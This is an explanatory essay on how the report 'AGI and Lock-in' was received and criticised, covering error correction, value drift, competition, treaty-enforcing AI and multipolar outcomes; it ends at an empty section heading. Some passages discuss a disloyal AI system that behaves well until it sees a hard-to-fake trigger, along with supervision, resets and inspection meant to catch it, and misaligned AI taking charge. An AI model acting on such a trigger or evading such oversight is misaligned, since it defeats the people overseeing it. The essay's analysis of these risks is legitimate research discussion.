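# Reception and critiques of "AGI and Lock-in"

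## What does "AGI and Lock-in" claim, and how was it received?

"AGI and Lock-In" (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a human can, would make it technologically feasible to preserve a wide variety of values and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years, plausibly trillions. The report appeared on 29 October 2022 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site where many writers are longtermists, people who give great moral weight to how present choices affect the far future. The forum post contains a six-page summary. The full forty-page document, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), is on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, with a release date almost a year later than the post.

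No government has lasted like that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. "AGI and Lock-in" lists the usual reasons: invasion, the death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from inside. The Forethought text argues that these causes matter much less once a state no longer has to run on people who age, die and want things of their own, and once no outside power can threaten it.

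### The argument in three steps

Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, an institution could preserve whole minds, whereas writing preserves very little of what a person thinks. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would make of a technology they never saw. The preserved minds might be human brains emulated on computers, or new AI systems that had spent years questioning the founders about how their principles apply to unusual cases. Either kind could be stored as data and protected by digital error correction. In the simplest version, the institution keeps several copies of every bit and restores whichever value most copies have, so the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Finnveden later estimated, in reply to a comment, that five copies of each bit would very probably keep a petabyte intact for a billion years.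 Storing copies in distant places guards against earthquakes and fires.

Even a perfectly stored value has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the second step is to replace the institution's staff with AGI. If AGI can do every job that keeps the institution going, the institution doesn't need to rely on people with divided loyalties. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also requires a way to keep an aligned system's values stable, since a system that works in the real world has to keep learning, and learning might change them.

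The remedy for drift that Finnveden and colleagues rely on most is to keep consulting the original version of a mind. For a hard decision, the institution starts a fresh copy in that original state, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. It can present the facts differently to several copies, in case the presentation affects the ruling. It also resets everyday systems often and has systems that have seen less of the world supervise those that have seen more. An institution worried enough about drift could forbid philosophy altogether or halt technological progress, though a civilisation that halted progress too early might still be on Earth when the Sun destroys it.

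The third step is about whether anything could dislodge a dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power over the world at least for a time. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that natural disasters mostly could not. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, which ruins harvests, but machines that run on nuclear power or stored energy don't need harvests. People would also struggle to dislodge the institution, because it could deploy far more loyal AI systems than there are humans. The Forethought text estimates the cost of the extreme case, in which one human-level AI watches each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end chips whose combined speed probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. The authors expect the price to fall a long way, but they doubt that so much surveillance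 would be needed. It might be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or slipping away to settle space. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and any physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

### Definitions, confidence and limits

"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as AI advanced enough that somebody could build a system to do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. It does not assume superintelligence. In the Forethought text, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction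 counts as a lock-in event under this definition.

"AGI and Lock-in" treats global value lock-in as the most worrying case. This occurs when many different values might at first have ended up guiding the powerful, but later all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in need not last until the end of civilisation; a few million years would count if it substantially affected how good the future is.

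The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues drop "impossible" because their scenarios involve minds built to dislike certain changes, and for such minds there is little difference between being unable to change and being unwilling to. They admit that a drawback of their definition is that it groups a tyrant's snap decision with the settled view of an open-minded society that has already thought through every argument it could find.

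"AGI and Lock-in" also states how confident it is in parts of its argument. In the Forethought text, storage and defence "seem solid", while faithful pursuit is "somewhat less certain". The authors know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources. Their confidence also depends on the time span. Stability for millions of years on Earth looks easiest, because a society willing to stagnate could achieve it. Trillions of years would require space travel and involve physics that humans have studied for only a few centuries. Aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. The weaker claim they regard as fairly robust is that its feasibility deserves a probability of at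 least 20%.

That 20% concerns whether such a society could exist, given AGI and people determined to build one. Finnveden and colleagues set aside the question of whether anybody will build one near the top of their summary and discuss it only briefly. They allow that the future may be less open than their argument suggests, because perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goal they could not later revise, or perhaps most people would reach similar moral views after enough thought. They also suspect that stability might need less effort than they describe. Values might settle by default in a world where no new technologies are left to invent, people don't age and aligning AI takes few resources, provided that an AI system's goals don't affect how well it competes.

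The other limit is that the third step is conditional. The institution could carry on for millions of years if the great majority of military and economic powers joined in creating it and gave it the means to defend itself. "AGI and Lock-in" therefore mainly addresses how dominance might last, and makes only brief, openly speculative remarks on how anyone comes to hold it. Much of the criticism, whether of this report or of earlier work on lock-in, concerns one of these two limits.

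### From informal notes to a standard reference

Holden Karnofsky had called for such a report a year earlier. In a series of essays, he argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he conceded that his case for that part was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he had no in-depth technical report to cite, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He thought most of his argument would hold without lock-in, but he wanted someone to look into it further.

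According to an interview Lukas Finnveden gave to Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, Riedel had about fifty pages of notes, written partly with input from Carl Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill was then writing *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which has a chapter on value lock-in, and wanted a finished version to cite. Riedel had no time to write one, so Finnveden took over as lead author.

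Four days after the report appeared on the forum, a curator who posts as Lizka highlighted it for readers, calling the topic important and praising the authors for spelling out what they were not claiming. But Lizka's own bullet-point summary, in Finnveden and colleagues' forum thread, blurred one of those limits. It said the current powers "could come together" and use AGI to make such an institution. The report assumes that these powers agree, while the summary makes their agreement sound like a finding. Finnveden thanked Lizka and did not correct the summary.

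Around the new year, van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write Future Matters, ranked the report among the most important recent contributions to longtermist macrostrategy, the study of which large developments matter most for the far future. The report drew much more praise than direct argument. A handful of readers commented on the forum, several only to ask for clarification, and most writing about the report elsewhere summarizes or reuses it.

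On LessWrong, a neighbouring forum with a strong interest in AI risk, Formation Research, a small nonprofit devoted to lock-in, reused Finnveden's definition. *What is Lock-In?* adopts it as the best available but gives it a different meaning. It defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time, so the Great Wall of China qualifies, whereas Finnveden and colleagues required a sharp drop in uncertainty about how things will turn out. Finnveden is partly responsible for the confusion, since Formation Research quotes his explanation of lock-in to Future Matters as "predictable stability".

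MacAskill took the definition in the opposite direction. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) calls the report the best discussion of lock-in he knows and points out that, under its definition, a feature can be locked in while still changing, as long as its eventual course has become much easier to predict. This is the report's most prominent endorsement, but it is not fully independent, since MacAskill had wanted the work done and Forethought hosts both texts. The report also hasn't become the standard citation for the idea. *Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the founder of Formation Research, credits the concept of AI lock-in to Nick Bostrom in 2005 and MacAskill in 2025.

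### Does the argument assume that alignment succeeds?

The most basic objection to "AGI and Lock-in" itself came from the philosopher Michael Plant, who commented on 3 November 2022 under Finnveden and colleagues' post and said he had only skimmed the report. Plant wrote that the authors worry about lock-in because people will be able to align AI, whereas those who are most pessimistic about AI expect alignment to fail. The report also relies on resetting systems that drift, which Plant described as "turning the AGI off and on again". The pessimists say nobody will be able to do that either.

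Finnveden replied by quoting the report's caveat that alignment is probably achievable "given sufficient time and effort" and that whether it will happen is a different question. He added that pessimists tend to agree it is achievable, quoting one of the best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has written that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks the danger is that nobody has that textbook and the first critical attempt has to work.

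The charge of inconsistency fails because a problem that can be solved in a century may still go unsolved in the time available. Lock-in also requires solving an easier version of the problem than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. According to the Forethought text, human-level systems would be enough, their values would only need to be close to those of the founders, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could prevent the use of unaligned competitors.

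That last concession, however, makes the second step of the argument depend on the third. Finnveden told Future Matters that he was imagining a world coordinated enough, for a time, that aligned AI systems would not have to compete with misaligned ones. Somebody has to bring about that coordination before alignment gets easy, and if the major powers are racing each other instead, they face the harder version of the problem. Resetting depends on the same thing. Restoring a human-level system that one already controls is easy, but the pessimists are thinking of a more capable system that resists. Finnveden's reply did not address this half of Plant's comment. His best answer would be that resets are meant to maintain alignment, not to achieve it.

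Another commenter, N N, asked what would follow if the authors did disagree with the pessimists. The disagreement has little bearing on the feasibility claim, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding what to worry about, since the more likely alignment is to fail, the fewer the futures in which humans choose what to lock in. The same disagreement had already come up over MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Van der Merwe and Stafforini highlighted a passage from Kelsey Piper's review of the book, in which Piper observes that most longtermists in AI safety fear that humans will fail to give AI systems the goals they want, while MacAskill thinks it more likely that humans will succeed and build in the parochial values of this century. Finnveden does not side firmly with MacAskill on this. In the interview he called it "very unclear" whether alignment will be solved in practice. If alignment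 fails, he and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary human history. They do not address whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a different objection to the word "feasible". When Riedel repeated in the thread that the authors were arguing mostly for technological feasibility, Wei Dai replied that expected cost might be the better question. If the only workable method of lock-in threw away 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that the method worked. He then partly withdrew the criticism as possibly unfair. He already thought it fairly clear that lock-in was feasible for anyone willing to bear extreme costs, and he wanted to know whether it could be done at a lower cost.

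## Would values keep changing through drift and competitive selection?

An institution's values could change because its hardware makes random errors, because its AI systems learn things, or because competition rewards some values more than others. Finnveden and colleagues' answer to random errors is convincing, and their answer to learning is plausible but incomplete. Their answer to competition works only if one power already dominates.

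### Random errors

In Finnveden and colleagues' forum thread in November 2022, the economist Philip Trammell raised a doubt about data storage. Extra copies make an error less likely in any given year, but for any number of copies, an error becomes probable over a long enough time. Trammell asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to be for the chance of an error over a billion years to fall below 1%.

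Finnveden replied a month later with an estimate that started from the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. If the computer takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit once a day, an error lasts only if most of the copies flip on the same day.

| Copies of each bit | What causes a lasting error | Outcome over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One flip | A single bit survives with probability 0.4% |
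| 3 | Two flips on one day | A single bit almost certainly survives, but a petabyte still picks up a million or more errors |
| 5 | Three flips on one day | The whole petabyte survives with probability of about 99.99% |

Ten different combinations of three copies out of five can fail together, so the chance of losing a given bit on a given day is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². A billion years contains 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, and a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Multiplying the three numbers gives about one chance in ten thousand that any bit is lost in that time.

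Daily votes don't help if an earthquake destroys the machine, so Finnveden added four more sites. He supposed that each site had a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, which he thought pessimistic, and that the institution replaced a lost copy within a day. The probability that at least one site would be working at all times during the billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites requires 25 times the original storage.

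Trammell pointed out that a billion years is arguably only a small fraction of the possible future. But the storage requirement grows very slowly with time. By the same arithmetic, seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 times the original storage, would be enough for a trillion years. Plain repetition is also inefficient, and the Forethought text describes codes that achieve the same reliability with much less extra data. The estimate depends on a functioning civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old drives, since no code can recover data from a disk that has lost its magnetism. It also depends on errors being independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults.

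Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to redundancy might lose out to rivals that didn't. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if it applied to every bit the civilisation used, but he thought that only a few crucial files needed this protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. He also suggested that stability might help a competitor, because random errors might act more like cancer than like a slow change of values, splitting an institution into factions that a united enemy could conquer. Even an institution that didn't care about drift would then want to prevent these errors.

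Trammell added that even a world government with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden expected such a government to have so many resources that most value systems would give up the storage for protection against drift anyway. The exceptions would be values that care less about the distant future or don't much mind the most likely kinds of drift. These questions concern what an institution would want and don't undermine the technical claim, so random error is the weakest basis for criticism among the possible sources of change.

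### Learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent a correctly running program from learning something new and ending up with different goals.

In the forum thread in January 2023, Jim Buhler asked whether drift had to be a problem. He suggested that an AGI's goals might be cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance in an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Such a system could learn anything without its values changing, so lock-in would be the default and nobody would need a specially designed institution to prevent drift. Finnveden agreed that this would make the report's section on drift mostly irrelevant, because storing the values securely would be enough. He had mostly been imagining a messier system, with values spread across many heuristics and intuitions, as human values seem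 to be.

Finnveden may have conceded too much. The Forethought text points out that most goals refer to other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if those concepts shift. For example, an AI system told to preserve democracy needs some idea of what a citizen is. If that idea changes after people start copying minds, following the same written values could lead the system to do something the people who wrote them never intended.

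For the messier case, Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards besides resetting systems and consulting the original minds. One is to centralize the interpretation of the institution's values. The other systems then need only be aligned with the central interpreters, which is easier to check than alignment with a complicated set of values. They can refer unfamiliar cases to the interpreters for a ruling. The institution could also run several interpreters and settle their disagreements before any ruling takes effect, so that one faulty interpreter could not corrupt everything.

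"AGI and Lock-in" also describes how the institution might notice drift. If a less-informed copy of a mind hears a fair summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, and concludes that the better-informed copy has broken a rule the less-informed one never wanted broken, something has probably gone wrong. Another warning sign is copies reaching different verdicts depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. A sufficiently cautious institution could respond by choosing a safe but second-best option and training weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument, so that nobody has to think about it again.

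However, testers can't produce every situation a system might meet. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. The authors propose supervising systems closely whenever something unprecedented appears, and inspecting their internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay heavily could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection.

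The last safeguard is voting, in which the institution puts a question to many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority. Finnveden and colleagues recommend this only for drift that is "effectively random". Suppose that each of 101 copies has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging a case. The majority will practically never be wrong if their mistakes are independent, but if a single bad argument misleads every copy that hears it, the vote is no more reliable than asking one copy. In the same thread, Wei Dai worries about persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, and the copies would share those mistakes.

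Mistakes might also stop being independent once the copies can talk to each other. Finnveden and colleagues would have the copies discuss hard decisions, which could let one copy's mistake spread to the rest. The institution might do better to collect separate votes from freshly reset copies before letting them talk. That would keep one copy's mistake from influencing the other votes, but it wouldn't protect against an argument that fools each copy separately.

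### Competition between values

The best-known case for continued change is Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an August 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. It came out before *AGI and Lock-in*, and Finnveden and colleagues cite it as a response to MacAskill. Hanson, an economist who has written at length about competition among emulated minds, accuses MacAskill of mixing up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent anyone from deviating. Alternatively, nobody might take over, and competition in a stable universe might gradually make the fittest values the most common.

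The report's definition of global value lock-in could cover both outcomes, because it requires only that the powerful end up with a much narrower range of values than had seemed possible. Whether convergence through competition qualifies depends on how predictable the winning values were. If a well-informed observer could have predicted them, the future was already settled and no later event locked it in. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this possibility. They say that a reasonable case could be made for a future of evolution towards maximal reproductive fitness, and that their claim about feasibility is compatible with a strong tendency in that direction.

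Hanson mainly disputes the step from immortality to lock-in. He argues that immortality doesn't produce dominance, since we can easily imagine immortals competing, and people until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal even though bacteria compete fiercely. He also argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically, but it "consistently rots" and its values change too.

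Software is a better analogy than firms and nations, and so more damaging to the report. Firms and nations rely on people who have their own aims and eventually leave, and under the report's plan, loyal AI systems would replace those people. Software rots largely because programmers keep changing it and the systems around it change, rather than because its bits decay. An institution that keeps learning and adapting faces the same difficulty, and the report's surest remedy is to stop adapting. Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that nothing else can disturb. He and Finnveden are closer on this point than they first appear, since Finnveden wrote most of the report with messier systems in mind.

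In an earlier post, *On Value Drift* (2018), which the report also cites, Hanson argued that AI doesn't make the problem of value drift much worse. He thought human culture was already flexible enough to express a very wide range of values, and he expected early AI systems to take on social roles close to human ones. If so, people who worry about drift have no special reason to focus on AI. Finnveden and colleagues could accept all of this, because their claim is that AGI would provide a way to stop drift, whatever its cause.

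Hanson's final objection is that a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would still meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". The Forethought text gives a similar timescale and treats aliens as the main exception to its argument. Lock-in, as the paper defines it, requires only a few million years, so the objection affects only the more ambitious claim about trillions of years. Even then, each civilisation's values could survive contact if military technology made occupied territory impossible to conquer. The expansion of space will also put all but a few dozen neighbouring galaxies out of reach in about 150 billion years, so an institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never face outsiders again.

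### Could values stop affecting who wins?

Hanson's review leaves open why some values would do better than others among highly capable AI systems. An argument that circulated on LessWrong and the EA Forum offers a possible explanation. It challenges a common assumption in those communities, that values and competition will soon be decoupled, rather than the report specifically.

Competition could keep changing values because values affect success. Agents who like hard work, for example, tend to gain more resources than agents who like leisure. The usual reply is that a sufficiently intelligent agent's values won't put it at a disadvantage in the long run, because it can recognize this and copy a more competitive agent's strategy for as long as necessary. An agent who likes leisure can work hard first and use the resources it gains for leisure later.

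The rejoinder is that postponing one's goals works only if one's future self and successors still share them, and ensuring that takes effort. An agent that wants its successors to keep exactly its values has to test each new design, limit how freely it copies itself and perhaps avoid unfamiliar experiences. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to hold power can skip these precautions and expand faster. Selection would then favour agents that care somewhat less about stability, but not completely indifferent ones, because agents whose successors resemble them leave more descendants like themselves. The stability of values would settle at some intermediate level, and values would continue to change.

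Some historical evidence supports this. Countries whose colonies broke away have still had enormous influence through them, and the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. But human societies have never been able to inspect a successor's mind or restore an earlier version of it.

The strength of the effect would depend mainly on how much effort it takes to check a successor. Critics of the argument expect that effort to become trivial, because a mature civilisation would have astronomical resources and an AI system that had worked out how to pass on its values could reuse the method in every later upgrade. Defenders reply that the task gets harder as the minds get more capable. A superintelligence could easily align a mind of human ability, but it might still struggle to align another superintelligence. The disagreement matters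 to "AGI and Lock-in" because decoupling is one of the conditions under which Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise by default. If checking successors stays hard, values won't stabilise by default and stability will require deliberate enforcement.

Continued selection might not destroy everything people care about. Beren Millidge, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (transcript from December 2025), traces human values to the same Malthusian competition that produced complex life. Competition among AI systems might also produce something of value, though nobody alive today would have chosen it.

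Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or substantial random drift. He considers this lack of choice the normal human condition. Nobody decided, for example, that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and social hierarchies stricter. He grants that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence. Garfinkel was questioning the common fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future, not replying to "AGI and Lock-in".

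Garfinkel's view conflicts with "AGI and Lock-in" less than it seems to. He thinks humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating strongly and then locking various things in. He also thinks that technological and economic change has mattered much more than drifting values. He estimates that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

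The report itself came up in a later EA Forum discussion, under Chris Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which shared a paper by Leonard Dung. One commenter argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, and that cultural and evolutionary forces could change them greatly even if people aligned AI. Someone replied that ruling groups can now become immortal and that digital minds will be possible, citing "AGI and Lock-in". The first commenter accepted that some forms of lock-in were likely but doubted that any group would be immortal in the sense of never changing or rotting. Hanson had made the same point about MacAskill, and citing immortality again doesn't answer it. The report's safeguards against drift and its account of dominance would support a better reply.

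### The report's replies

Finnveden and colleagues make two replies to the argument from competition. The simpler one is about technology. New inventions have often changed which values prosper, as when farming favoured hierarchy over equality. This would end at technological maturity, when people or AI systems have invented every major technology. If Garfinkel is right about what has driven social change, maturity would remove its largest cause. But this reply doesn't address the period before maturity, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make technological and social change exceptionally fast at first.

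The other reply in "AGI and Lock-in" doesn't depend on technological maturity. It argues that differences in values affect who wins only when the competitors start out roughly equal. Once one coalition dominates and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes, no new technology is likely to favour a rival's values so much that a powerless faction could overtake the coalition. An agent willing to expand recklessly gains nothing if the coalition stops it.

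Competition could continue among the coalition's own AI systems, and some of them might gain influence through behaviour that the founders never wanted. "AGI and Lock-in" addresses a version of this problem when it discusses computer viruses. Evolution needs variation, and error correction would practically eliminate the copying errors that supply variation in biology. AI systems would still differ because of their experiences, but frequent resets would limit those differences, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be spreading. This answer is reasonable for an institution on one planet but harder to apply across interstellar distances, where a supervisor's instructions take years to arrive. There, the argument relies on each expedition leaving with values that are already stable.

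The reply from dominance is therefore a strong one against selection, but it assumes that a dominant power will emerge, which Hanson doubts. He thinks only one of the scenarios MacAskill describes could produce such a power, the one in which a single AI system rapidly improves itself until it outmatches all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. In the 2024 discussion, Matthew Barnett, the main critic of Dung's paper, raised a related doubt, arguing that being very smart confers no overwhelming power in a world already full of very smart agents, just as owning a gun confers little when everybody else can have one.

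Finnveden and colleagues stipulate that most of the world's powers agree to create the dominant institution, so their claim that lock-in is feasible doesn't require a single AI system to outpace the rest. But if rival powers first spend decades using AGI to compete, the values they then choose to preserve may be the ones that helped them survive the competition, rather than the values people hold today.

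## Could rival powers agree on, or be forced into, a lasting order?

When Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting order is feasible, they assume that most of the world's powers already agree on it. In their short discussion of likelihood, they admit that reaching agreement looks like a "significantly larger obstacle than economic costs". They think the costs could be bearable because AGI might make the world extremely rich, and people who already live in luxury lose little by spending the surplus on stability. However, that wealth wouldn't give rival powers a reason to trust each other.

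"AGI and Lock-in" gives a selfish reason for leaders to want a stable order early. If AGI speeds up technology and politics, wars and shifts of power could come so fast that human rulers would need unusual stability just to survive their natural lifespans. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant vetting of important AI systems, making the order last much longer might take little extra effort.

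### A treaty that enforces itself

Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AGI could also make agreement easier. Powers with different values could settle on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and arm those systems to enforce it.

This proposal addresses what political scientists call a commitment problem. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives an example based on work by James Fearon. Two countries agree that one would win a war with 60% probability. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of what they are disputing. But the extra resources would make it stronger, and it could come back with new demands. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now. An enforcer that neither side could override would remove the fear of new demands.

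In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies the idea to treaties. Two countries could each use the methods the report describes for a single institution, provided they could verify that every military and law-enforcement AI in both countries would obey the treaty. He thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Some of these treaties would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

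Assadi is more doubtful. He cites the report as a reason to think humanity might be able to choose its future, but he questions whether adversaries could trust a machine they had built together. He calls such machines "treaty bots" and credits the idea to Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Shulman also co-wrote the report.

Assadi's evidence comes from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless to expert judges but does something malicious. The 2015 scenario was a disarmament treaty under which software would check whether an object was a real nuclear weapon. Contestants had to make the software approve fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling them while keeping its real weapons. The winning program changed how many bytes it compared, which let an object with very little fissile material pass.

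The contest doesn't show how often a well-funded inspection team would catch such a trick. Assadi also reports Lennart Heim's point that this trick may not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Still, the contestants were hiding a flaw in a short program that people could read. Assadi notes that if AGI systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

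Even if the enforcer were perfectly transparent, each country would still need to know that the other had no secret army of AI systems elsewhere. Interpretability can reveal a declared system's goals, but not the existence of a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Finding one requires searching the other country's territory, which governments have often refused to allow.

The countries would also have to survive until enforcement began. If they agreed to hand over their weapons to the enforcer on a certain day, a country that expected to lose its advantage then would have a reason to attack the day before. They could hand over control in small steps so that neither gained much by cheating at any step, but this works only if no single step decisively shifts the balance of power. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators under which countries would deposit large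 sums that they would forfeit if they broke environmental treaties, but a deposit is unlikely to deter a government that thinks it could win control of the world.

Better commitment technology could even make conflict worse. *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. It warns that several parties might lock in incompatible demands. If two countries each irrevocably instruct their AI systems to accept no less than 60% of a disputed territory, they can no longer compromise.

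The timing is also awkward, because the tools for verifying a treaty might not arrive until the leading country knows it is ahead. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes a case for striking some deals earlier, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because those deals tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. It recommends safeguards, including a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and a way to void clearly misconceived deals.

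Ignorance also helps only if both sides share it. If each side privately believes it would win, they may fail to find terms both accept. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that this failure is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He is writing about conflict between AI systems and humans, but countries whose strength depends on AI would face the same difficulty. The report's reply therefore identifies a possible enforcer but doesn't show how rivals would safely put it in charge.

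### Three ways competition could end

A year before the report, Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that technology could greatly weaken most of the forces that had stopped past rulers from keeping their societies unchanged, such as death and natural disasters. He thought competition was the exception, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside.

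Karnofsky was responding to "Will Tech Help Totalitarians", a critique posted in July 2021 on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky links to it in his collected Cold Takes essays, *The Most Important Century*. By his account, the post emphasised that military competition could keep the world changing. It came before both the report and Hanson's review of MacAskill.

Karnofsky replied that military competition might end with one power pulling far ahead, the major powers dividing up the galaxy by agreement, or space settlements proving much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi independently organises his paper around nearly the same possibilities: world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage. He argues that if none of them happens, competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, someone might give world government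 a 70% chance of failing, coordination a 60% chance of failing if world government does, and defence a 50% chance of having no strong advantage if both fail. That person should put the chance of such a future at 21% or more, setting aside extinction and AI takeover.

The most direct way to force rivals into an order is to outgrow them. Karnofsky suggests that developing AI that automates science a few months before rivals could be equivalent to a lead of several centuries. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because accelerating growth soon turns a small lead in time into a huge lead in capability.

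Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure seems too high. A country that repeated Britain's growth relative to everyone else would go from 15% to about 75%, which would still be far larger than any rival's share.

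But several countries might accelerate at almost the same time, and a large economy doesn't guarantee conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover apply here too. A country with most of the world's output might still have to bargain with a small nuclear power, unless it could block the missiles.

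Defence could produce a lasting order without conquest or a treaty. MacAskill argues that if nobody can profitably attack an occupied star system, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies beyond it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

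Defensive advantages on Earth have not lasted, as attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. Assadi's best historical case is the hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who could ignore farming societies until those societies had ships that could reach them. Space might protect settlers more permanently, but nobody knows whether the most advanced possible technology would favour defence.

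A defensive order would also lock in less than the dominant institution in "AGI and Lock-in" would, because it would preserve borders while the people inside them could still change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues count the scattering of independent groups through space as lock-in if it makes global coordination permanently impossible, but this need not lock in anybody's values. MacAskill's broader claim requires only that the first allocation of stars strongly affects the last one, even if some owners later trade or give theirs away.

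### Could rivalry itself be permanent?

The future may still be predictable even if competition doesn't end. Karnofsky distinguishes three long-run outcomes. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition chooses which features of its society to keep. In "predictable competitive dynamics", nobody chooses, but constant military competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings. He reads the Overcoming Bias critique as predicting this outcome, with a population so large that almost everyone must work constantly to survive. In "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

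Karnofsky argues that if this century settles whether we get lock-in or true dynamism, it may be the most important one, even if the answer is dynamism. This is a reasonable argument about importance, but it makes the claim about lock-in harder to test, since a world that kept changing forever would also support it.

Some EA Forum writers call a permanent rivalry "multilateral lock-in". The obvious objection is that rivalries tend to change. European countries fought each other for centuries, and most now cooperate in the European Union. A global autocracy could stay in power through surveillance and by controlling who succeeds its leaders, but nobody is in charge of keeping a rivalry going.

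Assadi describes a mechanism that might still produce a lasting order. Technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to spread everywhere before the conditions that favoured it disappear. If technology stopped advancing, the institutions that worked best at that level of technology could spread and then stay dominant indefinitely.

An EA Forum question, *Are competing nation states already in lock in*, presents an argument that the world is locked in today because countries arm themselves out of mutual distrust, and no powerful country will give up its power to an international body that could guarantee everyone's security. The questioner doesn't fully endorse the argument but uses it to challenge the view that pursuing a world government would increase the risk of lock-in.

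The argument shows that rivalry is hard to escape with present technology. But if AGI makes the instability of past governments a poor guide to the future, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, then the persistence of rivalry so far is a poor guide too. They add that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence is weak evidence that one won't form.

### Does a small yearly chance make lock-in inevitable?

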